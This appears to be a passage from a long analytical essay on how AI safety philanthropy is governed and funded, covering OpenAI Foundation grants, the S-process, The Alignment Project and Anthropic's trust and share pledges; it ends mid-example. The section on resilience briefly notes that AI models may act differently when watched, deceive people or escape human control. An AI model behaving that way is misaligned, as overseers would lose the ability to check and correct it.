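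It also matters whether the fallback is a percentage or a sum of money. If 10% of a $1 billion budget goes to safety, safety gets $100 million. If the budget then doubles and the fallback stays at $100 million, safety is guaranteed only 5%, which is what the commercially minded board wants. A foundation whose assets may double in a year would need a percentage fallback.

A veto gives its holder more leverage if it covers something the board badly wants. A safety body that could block the whole grants budget might persuade the board to spend more on safety in return for approval of the board's health grants. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already delay a profitable release, but it would misuse that power if it delayed a safe model to obtain grants for researchers.

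The proposer also loses most of its advantage if the other body can amend proposals. In the example where the experts get 35%, a board with the power to amend would change the figure to 20%.

### How the OpenAI Foundation approves grants

The procedure the OpenAI Foundation used for its People-First AI Fund, which supports community organisations, is the one about which most is known. It had these steps:

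1. Nonprofits applied in September and October 2025, and nearly 3,000 did so.
2. Reviewers read the applications in several stages. Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits* mentions external experts among them.
3. The foundation's board gave the shortlist its final consideration, according to Granted AI's *OpenAI's $50M People-First AI Fund*, a vendor's guide for applicants.
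4. The foundation announced grants to 208 organisations, about 7% of those that applied.

If the guide is right, the reviewers proposed grants and the board could block them. But the board presumably could also have changed the list or asked for a new one, so the reviewers couldn't make it a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The board had also already set the fund's budget and purpose, so the reviewers could influence which community groups received money but couldn't have moved any of it to AI safety.

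The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported that the foundation planned to follow its board's own recommendations for the last $9.5 million of the fund's first $50 million. The same people would therefore both propose and approve the grants for nearly a fifth of the money.

Wojciech Zaremba heads the AI resilience programme, which covers safety grants. He co-founded OpenAI and was still working there when the foundation appointed him, according to WTOP News. The health programme's leader, Jacob Trefethen, came from outside and had run a similar portfolio at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Zaremba knows the technology far better than most grantmakers. But a co-founder may find it awkward to propose money for OpenAI's critics, and a board that can only approve or reject his proposals would never see the grants he left out.

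The foundation doesn't appear to have published a rule on who must approve a safety grant, or on what happens to the money if the board rejects one. Without such a rule, the money presumably stays in the foundation's general funds, where the directors can spend it on health research or leave it in OpenAI shares. In the model's terms, the fallback for safety is close to zero. The directors might dislike that result, because they have publicly promised to fund AI resilience. But they can keep that promise with biosecurity grants and spend nothing on the safety of AI models.

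### The Nonprofit Commission could only advise

In 2025, while still negotiating its restructuring, OpenAI convened a temporary Nonprofit Commission to give it non-binding advice on its philanthropy. The members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta. WTOP News reports that they recommended giving the nonprofit much more money and consulting communities widely about how AI affects them.

OpenAI promised the $50 million fund that July in response. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) added another $50 million for 2026 and again credits the commission with the idea. According to Digital Watch, listening sessions and the commission's recommendations also shaped the applications. Granted AI lists commission members among those who took part in the review.

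The commission evidently had some influence without any formal power. Advice can change what directors want, and refusing it can be embarrassing if the advisers are well known. It is harder to tell how much OpenAI would have done anyway, because it was negotiating with two attorneys general about its charitable purpose at the time and had good reason to show that it took philanthropy seriously.

OpenAI also chose how to act on the advice. The first $50 million was about 0.04% of the $130 billion in shares that the foundation received a few months later. An advisory body has no recourse if the board ignores it, and a temporary one can't object the next year. The commission also wasn't a safety body. A similar panel of safety researchers might have directed some money towards their field, but the directors could have ignored their advice.

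### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a much more formal procedure, called the S-process. The fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later invested in Anthropic, and much of the money goes to AI safety. The "S" in "S-process" stands for simulation, because software simulates where the money would go under different choices about whom to trust.

Tallinn or one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers chooses people called speculators, who can award small early grants. The fund's 2026 rules guarantee consideration in the main process only to applicants who receive one of these grants. Evaluators called recommenders then study the applications, though a recommender can also add an applicant whom the speculators passed over.

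The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had 12 recommenders (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Each estimated how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant, and they revised their estimates after discussing them. Tallinn made similar estimates of the value of letting each recommender direct additional money. The software used these figures to calculate the grants, and Tallinn could then adjust the amounts.

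In an invented example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $400,000 to divide among three applicants. They score the value of each successive $100,000 as follows.

| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: testing laboratory | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ana: policy group | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Ana: theory group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: testing laboratory | 5 | 3 | 1 |
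| Ben: policy group | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: theory group | 9 | 7 | 2 |

If the funder trusts them equally, they take turns. Ana gives the first $100,000 to the testing laboratory, and Ben gives the next to the theory group. A second $100,000 for the laboratory is worth only 6 to Ana, while the same amount for the policy group is worth 7, so she chooses the policy group. Ben gives to the theory group again. The real software works the same way but moves money in much smaller amounts.

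The theory group gets half the money although Ana thinks it deserves nothing. Other rules would produce quite different grants from the same scores.

| Applicant | Ana and Ben take turns | Average of their scores | They take turns, but Ana can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Policy group | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Theory group | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

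The S-process favours applicants whom at least one recommender is excited about. That suits research in which good ideas often look odd to most experts. For example, the $200,000 recommended for AI Safety Camp, a training programme, in 2025 came entirely from the three recommenders on a track concerned with freedom. The six on the main track recommended nothing for it. The freedom track also accounted for 97% of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.6 million.

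A veto would protect better against harmful grants, since one enthusiastic recommender can be badly wrong. The 2025 round had a milder safeguard, an artificial recommender that used the average of everyone's scores and accounted for about a tenth of the $34.3 million recommended.

An earlier round did have a veto, described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). Any of the six recommenders could stop the group from officially endorsing a grant, which kept it off the list of endorsed recommendations and so protected the recommender's reputation. The funders could still pay for the grant.

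The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* states that the funders make the final decision in every round. Recommenders still have influence because Tallinn wants their judgment and has built a system to collect it. In 2025 the fund expected the freedom track to recommend $2–4 million. The track recommended about $14 million, presumably because Tallinn valued its choices, but he could also have reduced its share to nothing.

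This arrangement works well for a donor who already wants to fund safety and needs help choosing grants, but it would not protect safety money from a donor who had lost interest. If the OpenAI Foundation adopted the S-process, its grants might become better informed, but its directors could still decide each year how much money to put in.

### The Alignment Project

A donor can also give up all say over individual grants. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a research fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The gift was roughly a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million, according to Business Today.

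The institute selects the projects through its existing process, and an outside organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's grant. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million and may also get computing power and expert advice. OpenAI said its money would not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and would only let the fund support more projects that had already passed review.

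OpenAI argued that outside researchers can pursue ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. The fund covers fields as different as cryptography and cognitive science, and OpenAI wants some of the work to remain useful even if today's main methods for building AI stop improving. A developer that chose the projects itself would be tempted to favour research that helps its current products.

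When a grant is blocked, the fallback is far better for safety here than at the OpenAI Foundation. If the institute rejects one proposal, the money can go to another alignment project but not to health research or data centres. The dedicated fund reserves the money for alignment, so a disagreement over one grant can't reduce the total available for that work.

OpenAI still decides whether to give again. Researchers who hope for a second donation may avoid work that would annoy the company, even if it never contacts them. The account of the arrangement, including the promise not to interfere, also comes from OpenAI. But the risk is smaller than if OpenAI chose the projects, because the fund has other donors and the institute doesn't depend on OpenAI to exist. The main weakness is that the gift was small, about 0.04% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

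### No developer has formally divided these powers over its profits

No AI developer is publicly known to have a charter that gives one body the right to propose how to spend the developer's profits and another the right to block the proposal. There also doesn't seem to be a detailed published plan for such a system. Neither the Windfall Clause nor Anthropic's announcement of its public benefit fund settled who would choose the causes.

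OpenAI has parts of this system, but they apply to different decisions. The Safety and Security Committee can block a release but not a grant or a budget cut. The foundation's staff can suggest grants, but the directors don't have to vote on them.

A workable version for the OpenAI Foundation might let a panel of safety researchers propose a yearly safety budget, which the board could accept or reject but not amend. If the board rejected it, a fixed 10% of that year's grants would go to safety through an independent fund. With the preferences in the earlier example, where the board wants 20%, the panel would get 30%. If the board wanted only 5%, it would reject any proposal above 10%, and safety would still receive 10%.

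The foundation would also have to fix the total grants budget by some other rule. Otherwise a board that disliked the result could cut all grants and keep the money in shares. Ten percent of the budget would then be zero, however the foundation divided the power to propose and block grants.

### Overruled and restructured committees

The strongest objection to a plan like this is that companies get around their own committees. A company can choose members who won't cause trouble, withhold information from them, ignore their decisions or abolish the committee in a reorganisation. Critics who argue this think that outside pressure on AI companies has to come first, and that without it a committee only gives the public a false sense of security.

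Several events in the history of AI developers support them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days. The company later dropped its caps on investors' returns, and xAI quietly gave up its benefit corporation status.

The model can also allow for the board abolishing the safety body, in which case the veto is only as strong as the harm abolition would do to the board. In the earlier example, the board wants 5% for safety and the safety body defends a fallback of 10%. Suppose the bad publicity and legal trouble from abolishing the body would hurt the board as much as a safety share 3 points above its ideal. The board would rather abolish the body than accept 10%. But it would accept 8%, and the safety body would probably agree to that rather than disappear. If abolition hurt the board as much as a share 8 points above its ideal, the 10% would be safe.

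Defenders of committees can reply that this drawback depends partly on design. It nearly disappears if the board can change the rules by a simple vote, but it is much greater if a change needs the consent of an attorney general, as with OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California. A spending rule in that agreement would have been harder to remove than one in the foundation's internal policies.

Another reply is that a committee can be useful even when it is overruled. If it publishes its objections, employees, journalists and regulators learn that something is wrong and can put pressure on the company. But if its members have all signed confidentiality agreements, an overruled committee may do little good, and it could do harm if people assume that its silence means approval.

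Both replies have some merit, but neither protects a committee from a company that has enough money at stake and is willing to wait. Money that has already left the company is easier to protect. OpenAI could decide never to support The Alignment Project again, but it would struggle to recover grants that researchers had already received and spent.

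## What the OpenAI Foundation has funded

The OpenAI nonprofit gave very little money to outside organisations before it became rich. According to WTOP News, it spent $51 million in 2018, when it still ran OpenAI's research laboratory, and $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary. Most of the 2018 money presumably paid for OpenAI's own research, so the $48 million drop does not mean outside organisations lost that much in grants.

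| Period | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $51 million | All expenses |
| 2019 | $3.3 million | All expenses |
| 2023 | $2.6 million | Grants |
| 2024 | $7.6 million | Grants |
| 2025 | About $41 million | Grants |
| April to early December 2026 | $1 billion | Grants approved |
| April to early December 2026 | Several hundred million dollars | Grants paid |

In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI mentioned partnerships with Duke University, New York University's journalism institute and the American Journalism Project. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* gives both amounts for 2026 and attributes them to the foundation's new tax filing. That filing covers only 2025, so the 2026 figures probably came from the foundation itself.

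AI safety received a larger share of the foundation's grants in 2024 than in 2025, when the budget was larger. The two safety grants that Observer identified for 2024 total $1.95 million, about 26% of that year's grants. The $1 million grant to the Meridian Institute apparently went to the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors supported that fund with over $10 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

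Community organisations received $40.5 million of the roughly $41 million the foundation gave in 2025. The Associated Press (2025) reported that few of them were dedicated to technology. OpenAI had asked for projects on AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity. Allowing for rounding, this left at most about $1 million for everything else, so the foundation probably spent less on AI safety in the year it received its shares than in the year before.

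### The programmes of 2026

The current plan dates from 24 March 2026, when Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. He named four fields: life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. The foundation announced the first amount in the table before this plan and the others afterwards.

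| Programme | Amount | Date | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, first grants | $40.5 million | December 2025 | Awarded to 208 organisations |
| AI for Alzheimer's | $100 million | April 2026 | Planned grants |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | May 2026 | Committed, but not all for grants |
| AI resilience | Over $130 million | June 2026 | Close to final approval, unpaid |
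| People-First AI Fund, rest of the first $50 million | $9.5 million | June 2026 | Awarded |
| Public Data for Health | Over $125 million | September 2026 | Awarded to a first group of grantees |
| People-First AI Fund, second $50 million | $50 million | October 2026 | Awarded to 163 organisations |

The largest item, $250 million, is also the least certain to go entirely to grants. Siddarth and Zaremba describe it in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* as money for "grants, partnerships, and direct work", so the foundation may spend some of it on its own projects.

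The health grants are much easier to follow. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) names several of the projects. OpenADMET will produce open data on how drugs move through the body, which could help AI models predict which drugs will fail in trials. CTD Commons will try to obtain and publish the records of abandoned drugs. Researchers at the University of North Carolina will collect data for personalised cancer vaccines. Mahajan and Trefethen also explain what kinds of data they want to fund next, so other researchers can judge whether to apply.

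The first group of 208 organisations received community grants averaging about $195,000, and the 163 in the second group will receive an average of about $307,000. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists all the new grantees, which range from legal aid offices to local newsrooms. One of them, the Nashville Jazz Workshop, plans to make its concert archive searchable. Grantees can use any company's AI products or none.

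The announcements add up to about $655 million, excluding the first $50 million for community organisations, which the foundation had promised in 2025. The foundation had approved $1 billion by December, so at least roughly $345 million went to grants that these announcements don't cover, or to programmes that grew after they were announced. Some of that may have gone to AI resilience, but the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* says the $1 billion will also pay for "additional programs to be announced".

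By early December the foundation had reached its $1 billion target about four months early, if approved grants count as invested money. It had not yet paid out $1 billion. Funders often pay grants in yearly instalments, so the gap is not suspicious in itself, but a laboratory can't use money it will receive in 2028 to hire people now.

### Sums that are easy to count twice

The $1 billion plan includes the second $50 million for community organisations and early spending on the $25 billion commitment that Taylor announced in October 2025. Adding these figures together would count some grants twice.

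On 3 September 2026, OpenAI the company also committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support, according to Reuters' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. The first intended users include water utilities, electricity grid operators and community banks. This isn't a foundation grant, and much of it is discounts on OpenAI's own products, though it may do a lot of good.

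The foundation's total shouldn't include the $7.5 million for The Alignment Project either, because Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) names OpenAI as the donor, not the foundation. The commitment is still one of the clearest examples of OpenAI money going to independent safety researchers.

### The four parts of AI resilience

In March, AI resilience covered three areas: children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. By June the foundation had added cybersecurity. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes the four areas roughly as follows.

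- Biosecurity. The foundation wants to make it harder for people to obtain the knowledge and materials for a biological attack, and to detect outbreaks sooner. It prefers defences that work against many pathogens, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.
- Cybersecurity. Large companies can pay for their own defences, so the foundation plans to help important organisations that can't. It also wants to prepare for security problems that would arise only with artificial general intelligence.
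- AI model safety. This covers whether models are truthful, reliable and aligned, meaning that they do what people intend. The foundation wants to support independent evaluators, public systems for checking models in use, and alignment research.
- Young people. The first grants are to fund independent research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships, which could later inform product standards and schools' decisions.

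Zaremba considers AI's effects on the economy part of the same agenda, but the foundation runs that work as a separate programme because of its size. Including it under "AI resilience" could therefore raise the reported total from $130 million to $380 million without any more money going to safety research.

### How much goes to AI model safety

Zaremba names no grantees in his June essay and doesn't say how the $130 million divides among the four areas. He promised to share the grants soon. TMTPost doesn't break down the $1 billion by programme either. Neither source gives the amount approved for AI model safety, so it can only be estimated within a wide range.

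The low estimate assumes that AI resilience received only the $130 million of June. The high estimate gives it everything the foundation approved except the announced amounts for health, jobs and community organisations:

$1,000 million − $225 million − $250 million − $50 million = $475 million

The table shows what AI model safety would receive under each assumption. The percentages are shares of the $1 billion in approved grants.

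| AI model safety's part of the resilience grants | Resilience receives $130 million | Resilience receives $475 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $13 million (1.3%) | $48 million (4.8%) |
| 25% | $33 million (3.3%) | $119 million (11.9%) |
| 50% | $65 million (6.5%) | $238 million (23.8%) |

An equal split between the four areas would therefore give model safety between $33 million and $119 million. Even this range involves some guesswork. If the foundation had approved only half of its $250 million for jobs, for example, up to $125 million more could have gone to resilience.

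Even the low end would be a lot of money for this field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million in grants in its entire 2025 round, and not all of it was for AI safety. The foundation could match that with a quarter of its first resilience grants, but the public can't tell whether it did. The public also can't tell whether the money went to independent evaluators, who might embarrass OpenAI, or to research OpenAI would be happy to use.

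### From alignment to resilience

OpenAI's early team believed that the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem. Zaremba still calls alignment critical and central to the foundation's work, but he now thinks it is "only one part of the puzzle".

Zaremba compares AI to earlier general purpose technologies, inventions that change the whole economy. Edison's first power station lit up part of Manhattan in 1882. Fires and electrocutions followed, and some cities debated giving electricity up. People made it safe by adding one layer of protection after another, including insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories, and a national electrical code. He thinks AI needs a similar range of protections, but that people have far less time to develop them. Fire took millennia to make safe and electricity took decades, whereas AI is changing within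 years.

Part of this argument is convincing. Aligning OpenAI's models doesn't protect people from a competitor's models, or from an older model that criminals have modified. Clean indoor air and well-maintained software protect people no matter who built the AI, and would help even if the attacker were an AI system that had escaped human control. Biosecurity also has few natural funders, while AI companies already have commercial reasons to make their models reliable.

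The comparison with electricity is weaker for alignment itself. Unlike an electrical wire, an AI model may behave differently when an inspector is watching, and Zaremba himself warns that models could deceive people. Independent testers can certify only what their tests can detect, so some of his other layers depend on progress in alignment research. Cities could also learn from fires and rebuild, whereas people might not get a second attempt after losing control of a very capable AI system.

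One can also object that a programme this broad leaves less money for AI safety work. The foundation could keep its promise to fund AI resilience by paying for air filters, which would be useful even if AI didn't exist. Taylor's plan for biosecurity covers natural outbreaks as well as AI-enabled ones. On its website, the OpenAI Foundation says the programme supports technical solutions that maximise AI's benefits as well as those that reduce its risks.

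The strength of this objection depends partly on what counts as safety work. If it includes limiting the harm that people can do with AI, much of the biosecurity and cybersecurity work qualifies. That definition covers a grant to stop criminals from using AI to design a pathogen, but not one to prepare for seasonal flu. Research on how chatbots affect teenagers is a form of product safety, but it will do little to keep advanced AI under human control.

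In absolute terms, the broader programme has almost certainly brought more money to model safety than the $1.95 million in safety grants identified for 2024. That would take just over 1.5% of the $130 million.

Model safety's share of the budget, however, has probably fallen, perhaps by a lot. To match its 26% share in 2024, it would need about $256 million of the $1 billion. That is nearly twice the total of the resilience grants announced in June and more than half of the high estimate of $475 million. If the share has fallen, the main reason is health research, along with the jobs programme. Including biosecurity or cybersecurity in AI resilience matters less, because even the entire $130 million would be only 13% of the total.

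A smaller share of a much larger budget still benefits safety researchers this year. The smaller share becomes a problem if the budget stops growing, or if researchers come to rely on a programme whose directors can move the money to other work, such as air filters, next year. The foundation could answer most of the objection by publishing the amount for each of the four areas.

### The $25 billion commitment

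The foundation has still set no deadline for spending the $25 billion it promised to AI resilience and life sciences. Zaremba says only that it will do so "in the years ahead". How generous the promise is depends almost entirely on how quickly the foundation spends the money. Spread over ten years, it would be $2.5 billion a year, but over fifty years it would be $500 million a year, which is less than the foundation approved in eight months of 2026.

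Grants so far suggest a slow pace. The announced grants for health and AI resilience come to about $355 million. If the foundation approved that amount every eight months, it would need about 47 years to reach its $25 billion commitment. If all of the $1 billion except the money for jobs and community organisations went to these two programmes, the total would be $700 million every eight months, and the commitment would take about 24 years. The foundation is still growing, so it may well finish sooner, though the commitment would also allow it to take 47 years.

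The commitment doesn't divide the money between the two programmes, so the foundation could meet it by giving $24 billion to medical research and $1 billion to AI resilience. If model safety received a quarter of the resilience money over 24 years, it would get about $10 million a year, less than under any plausible reading of the 2026 figures.

### What share of its wealth the foundation gives away

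A foundation's payout rate is its yearly charitable spending divided by its assets. The table counts only grants as spending and divides them by the $167 billion in assets that EconoTimes reported for the end of 2025.

| Case | Amount per year | Payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| The plan of March 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| The pace of approvals from April to December 2026 | $1.5 billion | 0.9% |
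| The $25 billion commitment over ten years | $2.5 billion | 1.5% |
| A payout of 5% | $8.35 billion | 5% |

The foundation's payout rate for 2025 means little, because it owned the shares for only nine weeks of that year. It gave away almost three times the $14 million in assets it had in January.

The rate for 2026 is a better guide, though it depends on what counts as wealth. Without the warrant, which probably won't yield any shares for years, $1 billion a year is 0.7% of the foundation's assets. But the shares have gained value since, and if they are now worth $280 billion, the rate is less than 0.4%.

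The 5% figure comes from a rule for private foundations that doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but it is a useful comparison because many large US foundations have to meet it every year. To meet it, the OpenAI Foundation would have to give away about $8.35 billion, more than eight times its planned $1 billion. Safety researchers could not sensibly use all of that, but even a tenth of it, $835 million, would be more than six times the first resilience grants.

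### Whether to start slowly

Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, called the OpenAI Foundation's first community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, which quotes him, also notes that much of the wealth exists only on paper. That is a fair defence of the first grants, which the OpenAI Foundation announced five weeks after receiving its shares.

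The foundation also had hardly any staff to make larger grants. The nonprofit had one employee in 2024. Taylor announced the heads of the main programmes in March 2026, and by late June the foundation had still not found an executive director, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). New grantmakers who have to spend billions at once will probably fund weak projects, and they can do harm if a laboratory hires fifty people on a grant and then loses it.

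Another reason to expand AI safety funding slowly is that the field is small enough for one very large funder to change what researchers choose to work on. If most independent evaluators of OpenAI's models came to depend on the OpenAI Foundation for money, they might go easier on the company even if nobody asked them to. Slower growth gives other donors time to keep up, so that they still provide a significant share of the field's funding.

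The case for speed is strongest in safety because the work may lose value quickly. Waiting pays off only if the foundation's wealth grows faster than the usefulness of a grant declines. Suppose its shares gain 20% a year, while a dollar of safety work does 30% less good with each year of delay. After three years the foundation would have 1.73 times as much money, but each dollar would do only 0.34 times as much good:

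1.73 × 0.34 = 0.59

Waiting would therefore lose about two-fifths of the benefit. If the shares grow by 20% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the usefulness of each dollar declines by less than about 17% a year. If the shares doubled every year, waiting would be worthwhile even if usefulness declined by almost 50% a year. Nobody can measure the decline precisely, but Zaremba's comparison with fire and electricity implies that it is steep. He writes that people must build the protections alongside AI, which is hard to reconcile with a commitment that might take decades.

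Caution also doesn't explain why safety grants took longer than others. The foundation announced $100 million for Alzheimer's research in April 2026 and $250 million for jobs and the economy in May, but its first resilience grants were still unpaid in late June. Perhaps safety grants are harder to choose, or Zaremba needed time to learn a new job, while Trefethen had already overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants. Either reason would justify a delay of a few months, but not one of several years.

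The OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to review every safety project itself. The Alignment Project already had reviewers and suitable applicants when OpenAI gave it $7.5 million, and several other funds have experience choosing safety research. If the foundation gave $20 million to each of five such funds, it would spend $100 million, a tenth of its planned spending for the year, while its own staff learned the field. Researchers would also depend less on OpenAI's goodwill if several independent funds chose the projects.

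## Anthropic's trust and the donations of its founders, staff and investors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, makes no grants. The money for grants comes mainly from founders, employees and early investors who have said they will donate some of their shares.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and set up the present one in 2023. It said at the time that directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public's interests but still have good reason to put shareholders first, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. The trust is meant to make most of the directors accountable to someone other than shareholders.

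Anthropic's trust has five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enprise, and none of them is allowed to have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. Paul Christiano, one of the original five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

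The trust's power comes from a special class of stock called Class T. At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and later three as the company met time and fundraising milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven, and the trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined, according to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment.

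That majority may be weaker than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an AI-assisted digest of a Canadian news story, reports that the trust alone elects only three directors. It nominates a fourth, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Other shareholders elect the remaining three, and the founders have most of those votes. If the digest is right, a director whom both sides had accepted would cast the deciding vote in a dispute between the trust and the founders.

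The trust's Class T stock has "no economic rights", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. Unlike a charity with non-voting shares, the trust therefore has votes but no share of the profits. It can't fund researchers, but it also loses nothing if Anthropic delays a profitable model.

The trust can affect safety spending only through the directors it picks. It could choose people who insist on a large safety budget and remove those who let it shrink. But Anthropic doesn't expect it to intervene in everyday decisions, and the company's account of the trust's powers includes none comparable to the right of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to stop a release. The trust must receive notice of actions that could significantly change the company, but this gives it no veto.

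Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Narasimhan's appointment fits that description, although he has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines and so presumably has some experience in judging when a product is safe enough to sell.

### How shareholders can overrule the trustees

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed for changes to it. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees can make most changes with the agreement of either the board or the other shareholders. A "failsafe" also lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections later, when more would be at stake.

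The 2026 listing gave the co-founders a special share that carries a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder still at the company has an equal say in how to cast those votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Other employees receive another special class of stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough of the founders have left.

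If he is right, the trust protects well against outside investors but poorly against the founders. The founders would still need the employees' support, and many employees joined because they care about safety. But those employees also own shares, and at OpenAI in November 2023, nearly the whole staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

### The founders' pledge and the staff match

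Money can also reach safety work through shares that individuals give away. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity in the company. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the Associated Press valued this at $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. That is consistent with the prospectus, where the founders' holdings total about 1.7 billion shares, 80% of which would be worth $113 billion at that price.

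The pledges are not legally binding. Anthropic's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

Employees can also donate shares, which Anthropic matches. In 2022 job advertisements, it offered three shares for every one donated, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. For people who joined from 2025, it reportedly cut the match to one for one, on up to a quarter of their equity. Under the new terms, an employee with 100 shares can send at most 50 to charity, including the match, down from 200. Staff who had pledged under the older terms appear to have kept them.

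About half of Anthropic's employees take part. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares, priced at about $95 each, and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion. This ratio of 2.3 to 1 implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the older match.

Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because the new shares reduce their percentage of the company. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares, a little over 3% of the company, for pledges made before 30 September 2026. The programme cost $541 million in 2025, about 4% of Anthropic's operating expenses, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The cost is in shares, so it takes no cash from the company's own safety teams.

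### The company's own fund

Anthropic also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November 2026, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its board may, but need not, add up to 2% of the company each time the share price rises by half, starting from $83, so the first threshold is $124.50 and the second about $187. A threshold is met only if the price closes above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days and the ten-day average price is also above it.

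The fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so Anthropic has not yet given the shares away. The board decides on every payment until it approves a governance structure for the fund. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, told Boston 25 News that he was hopeful but wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests using the fund for large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. The fund may not be meant for safety research, which the company says it keeps in the business because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

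The promises differ a great deal in how firmly they bind anyone.

| Promise | Terms | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 80% of their equity | Not legally binding, and each founder can withdraw |
| Staff pledges | Up to 50% or 25% of an equity grant, depending on when the employee joined | The total depends on whether employees follow through |
| Anthropic's match | Three for one or one for one | Anthropic has reserved shares for it, but owes them only if the employee gives |
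| Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, with possible additions | Anthropic has transferred the shares to its own subsidiary and need not pay them out by any date |
| Shares already in a donor-advised fund | Whatever the donor has given | Irrevocable, but with no fixed date or recipient |

Together, the founders' pledges (about 8% of the company), the fund (5%) and the staff shares with their match (nearly 5%) come to about 18%. Anthropic's own figure is "roughly 20%".

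### From an employee's shares to a grant

Many of the staff shares will probably pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities that specialise in holding other people's donations. A donor who gives shares usually gets a tax deduction straight away but can't take the shares back. The charity legally owns them and can sell them. The donor then recommends grants, which the charity normally makes if the recipient qualifies.

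The gift is final, but it may be years before anyone can use the money, because US law doesn't require these funds to pay out anything in a given year. In November 2026, Anthropic itself pledged $50 million to such a fund at the San Francisco Foundation, for local nonprofits through 2027. The first payments, to a food bank, a shelter and similar groups, totaled $500,000.

Suppose an engineer named Maya joined Anthropic in 2022 and received 40,000 shares. She pledges 20,000 of them, the most that qualifies for a match. The 180-day limit on selling also covers gifts, so she may have to wait until mid-May 2027 to transfer them, though the limit could end sooner, after the company reports its results for early 2027. She then transfers the shares to a donor-advised fund, and Anthropic adds 60,000. The fund sells all 80,000 at $90 each, for $7.2 million.

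Maya recommends grants worth a tenth of the original sum each year and wants a quarter of them to go to a laboratory that tests AI models. The table compares her with a colleague who received the same number of shares in 2025 and has the same priorities.

| | Joined in 2022 | Joined in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares pledged | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Shares added by Anthropic | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Value at $90 a share | $7.2 million | $1.8 million |
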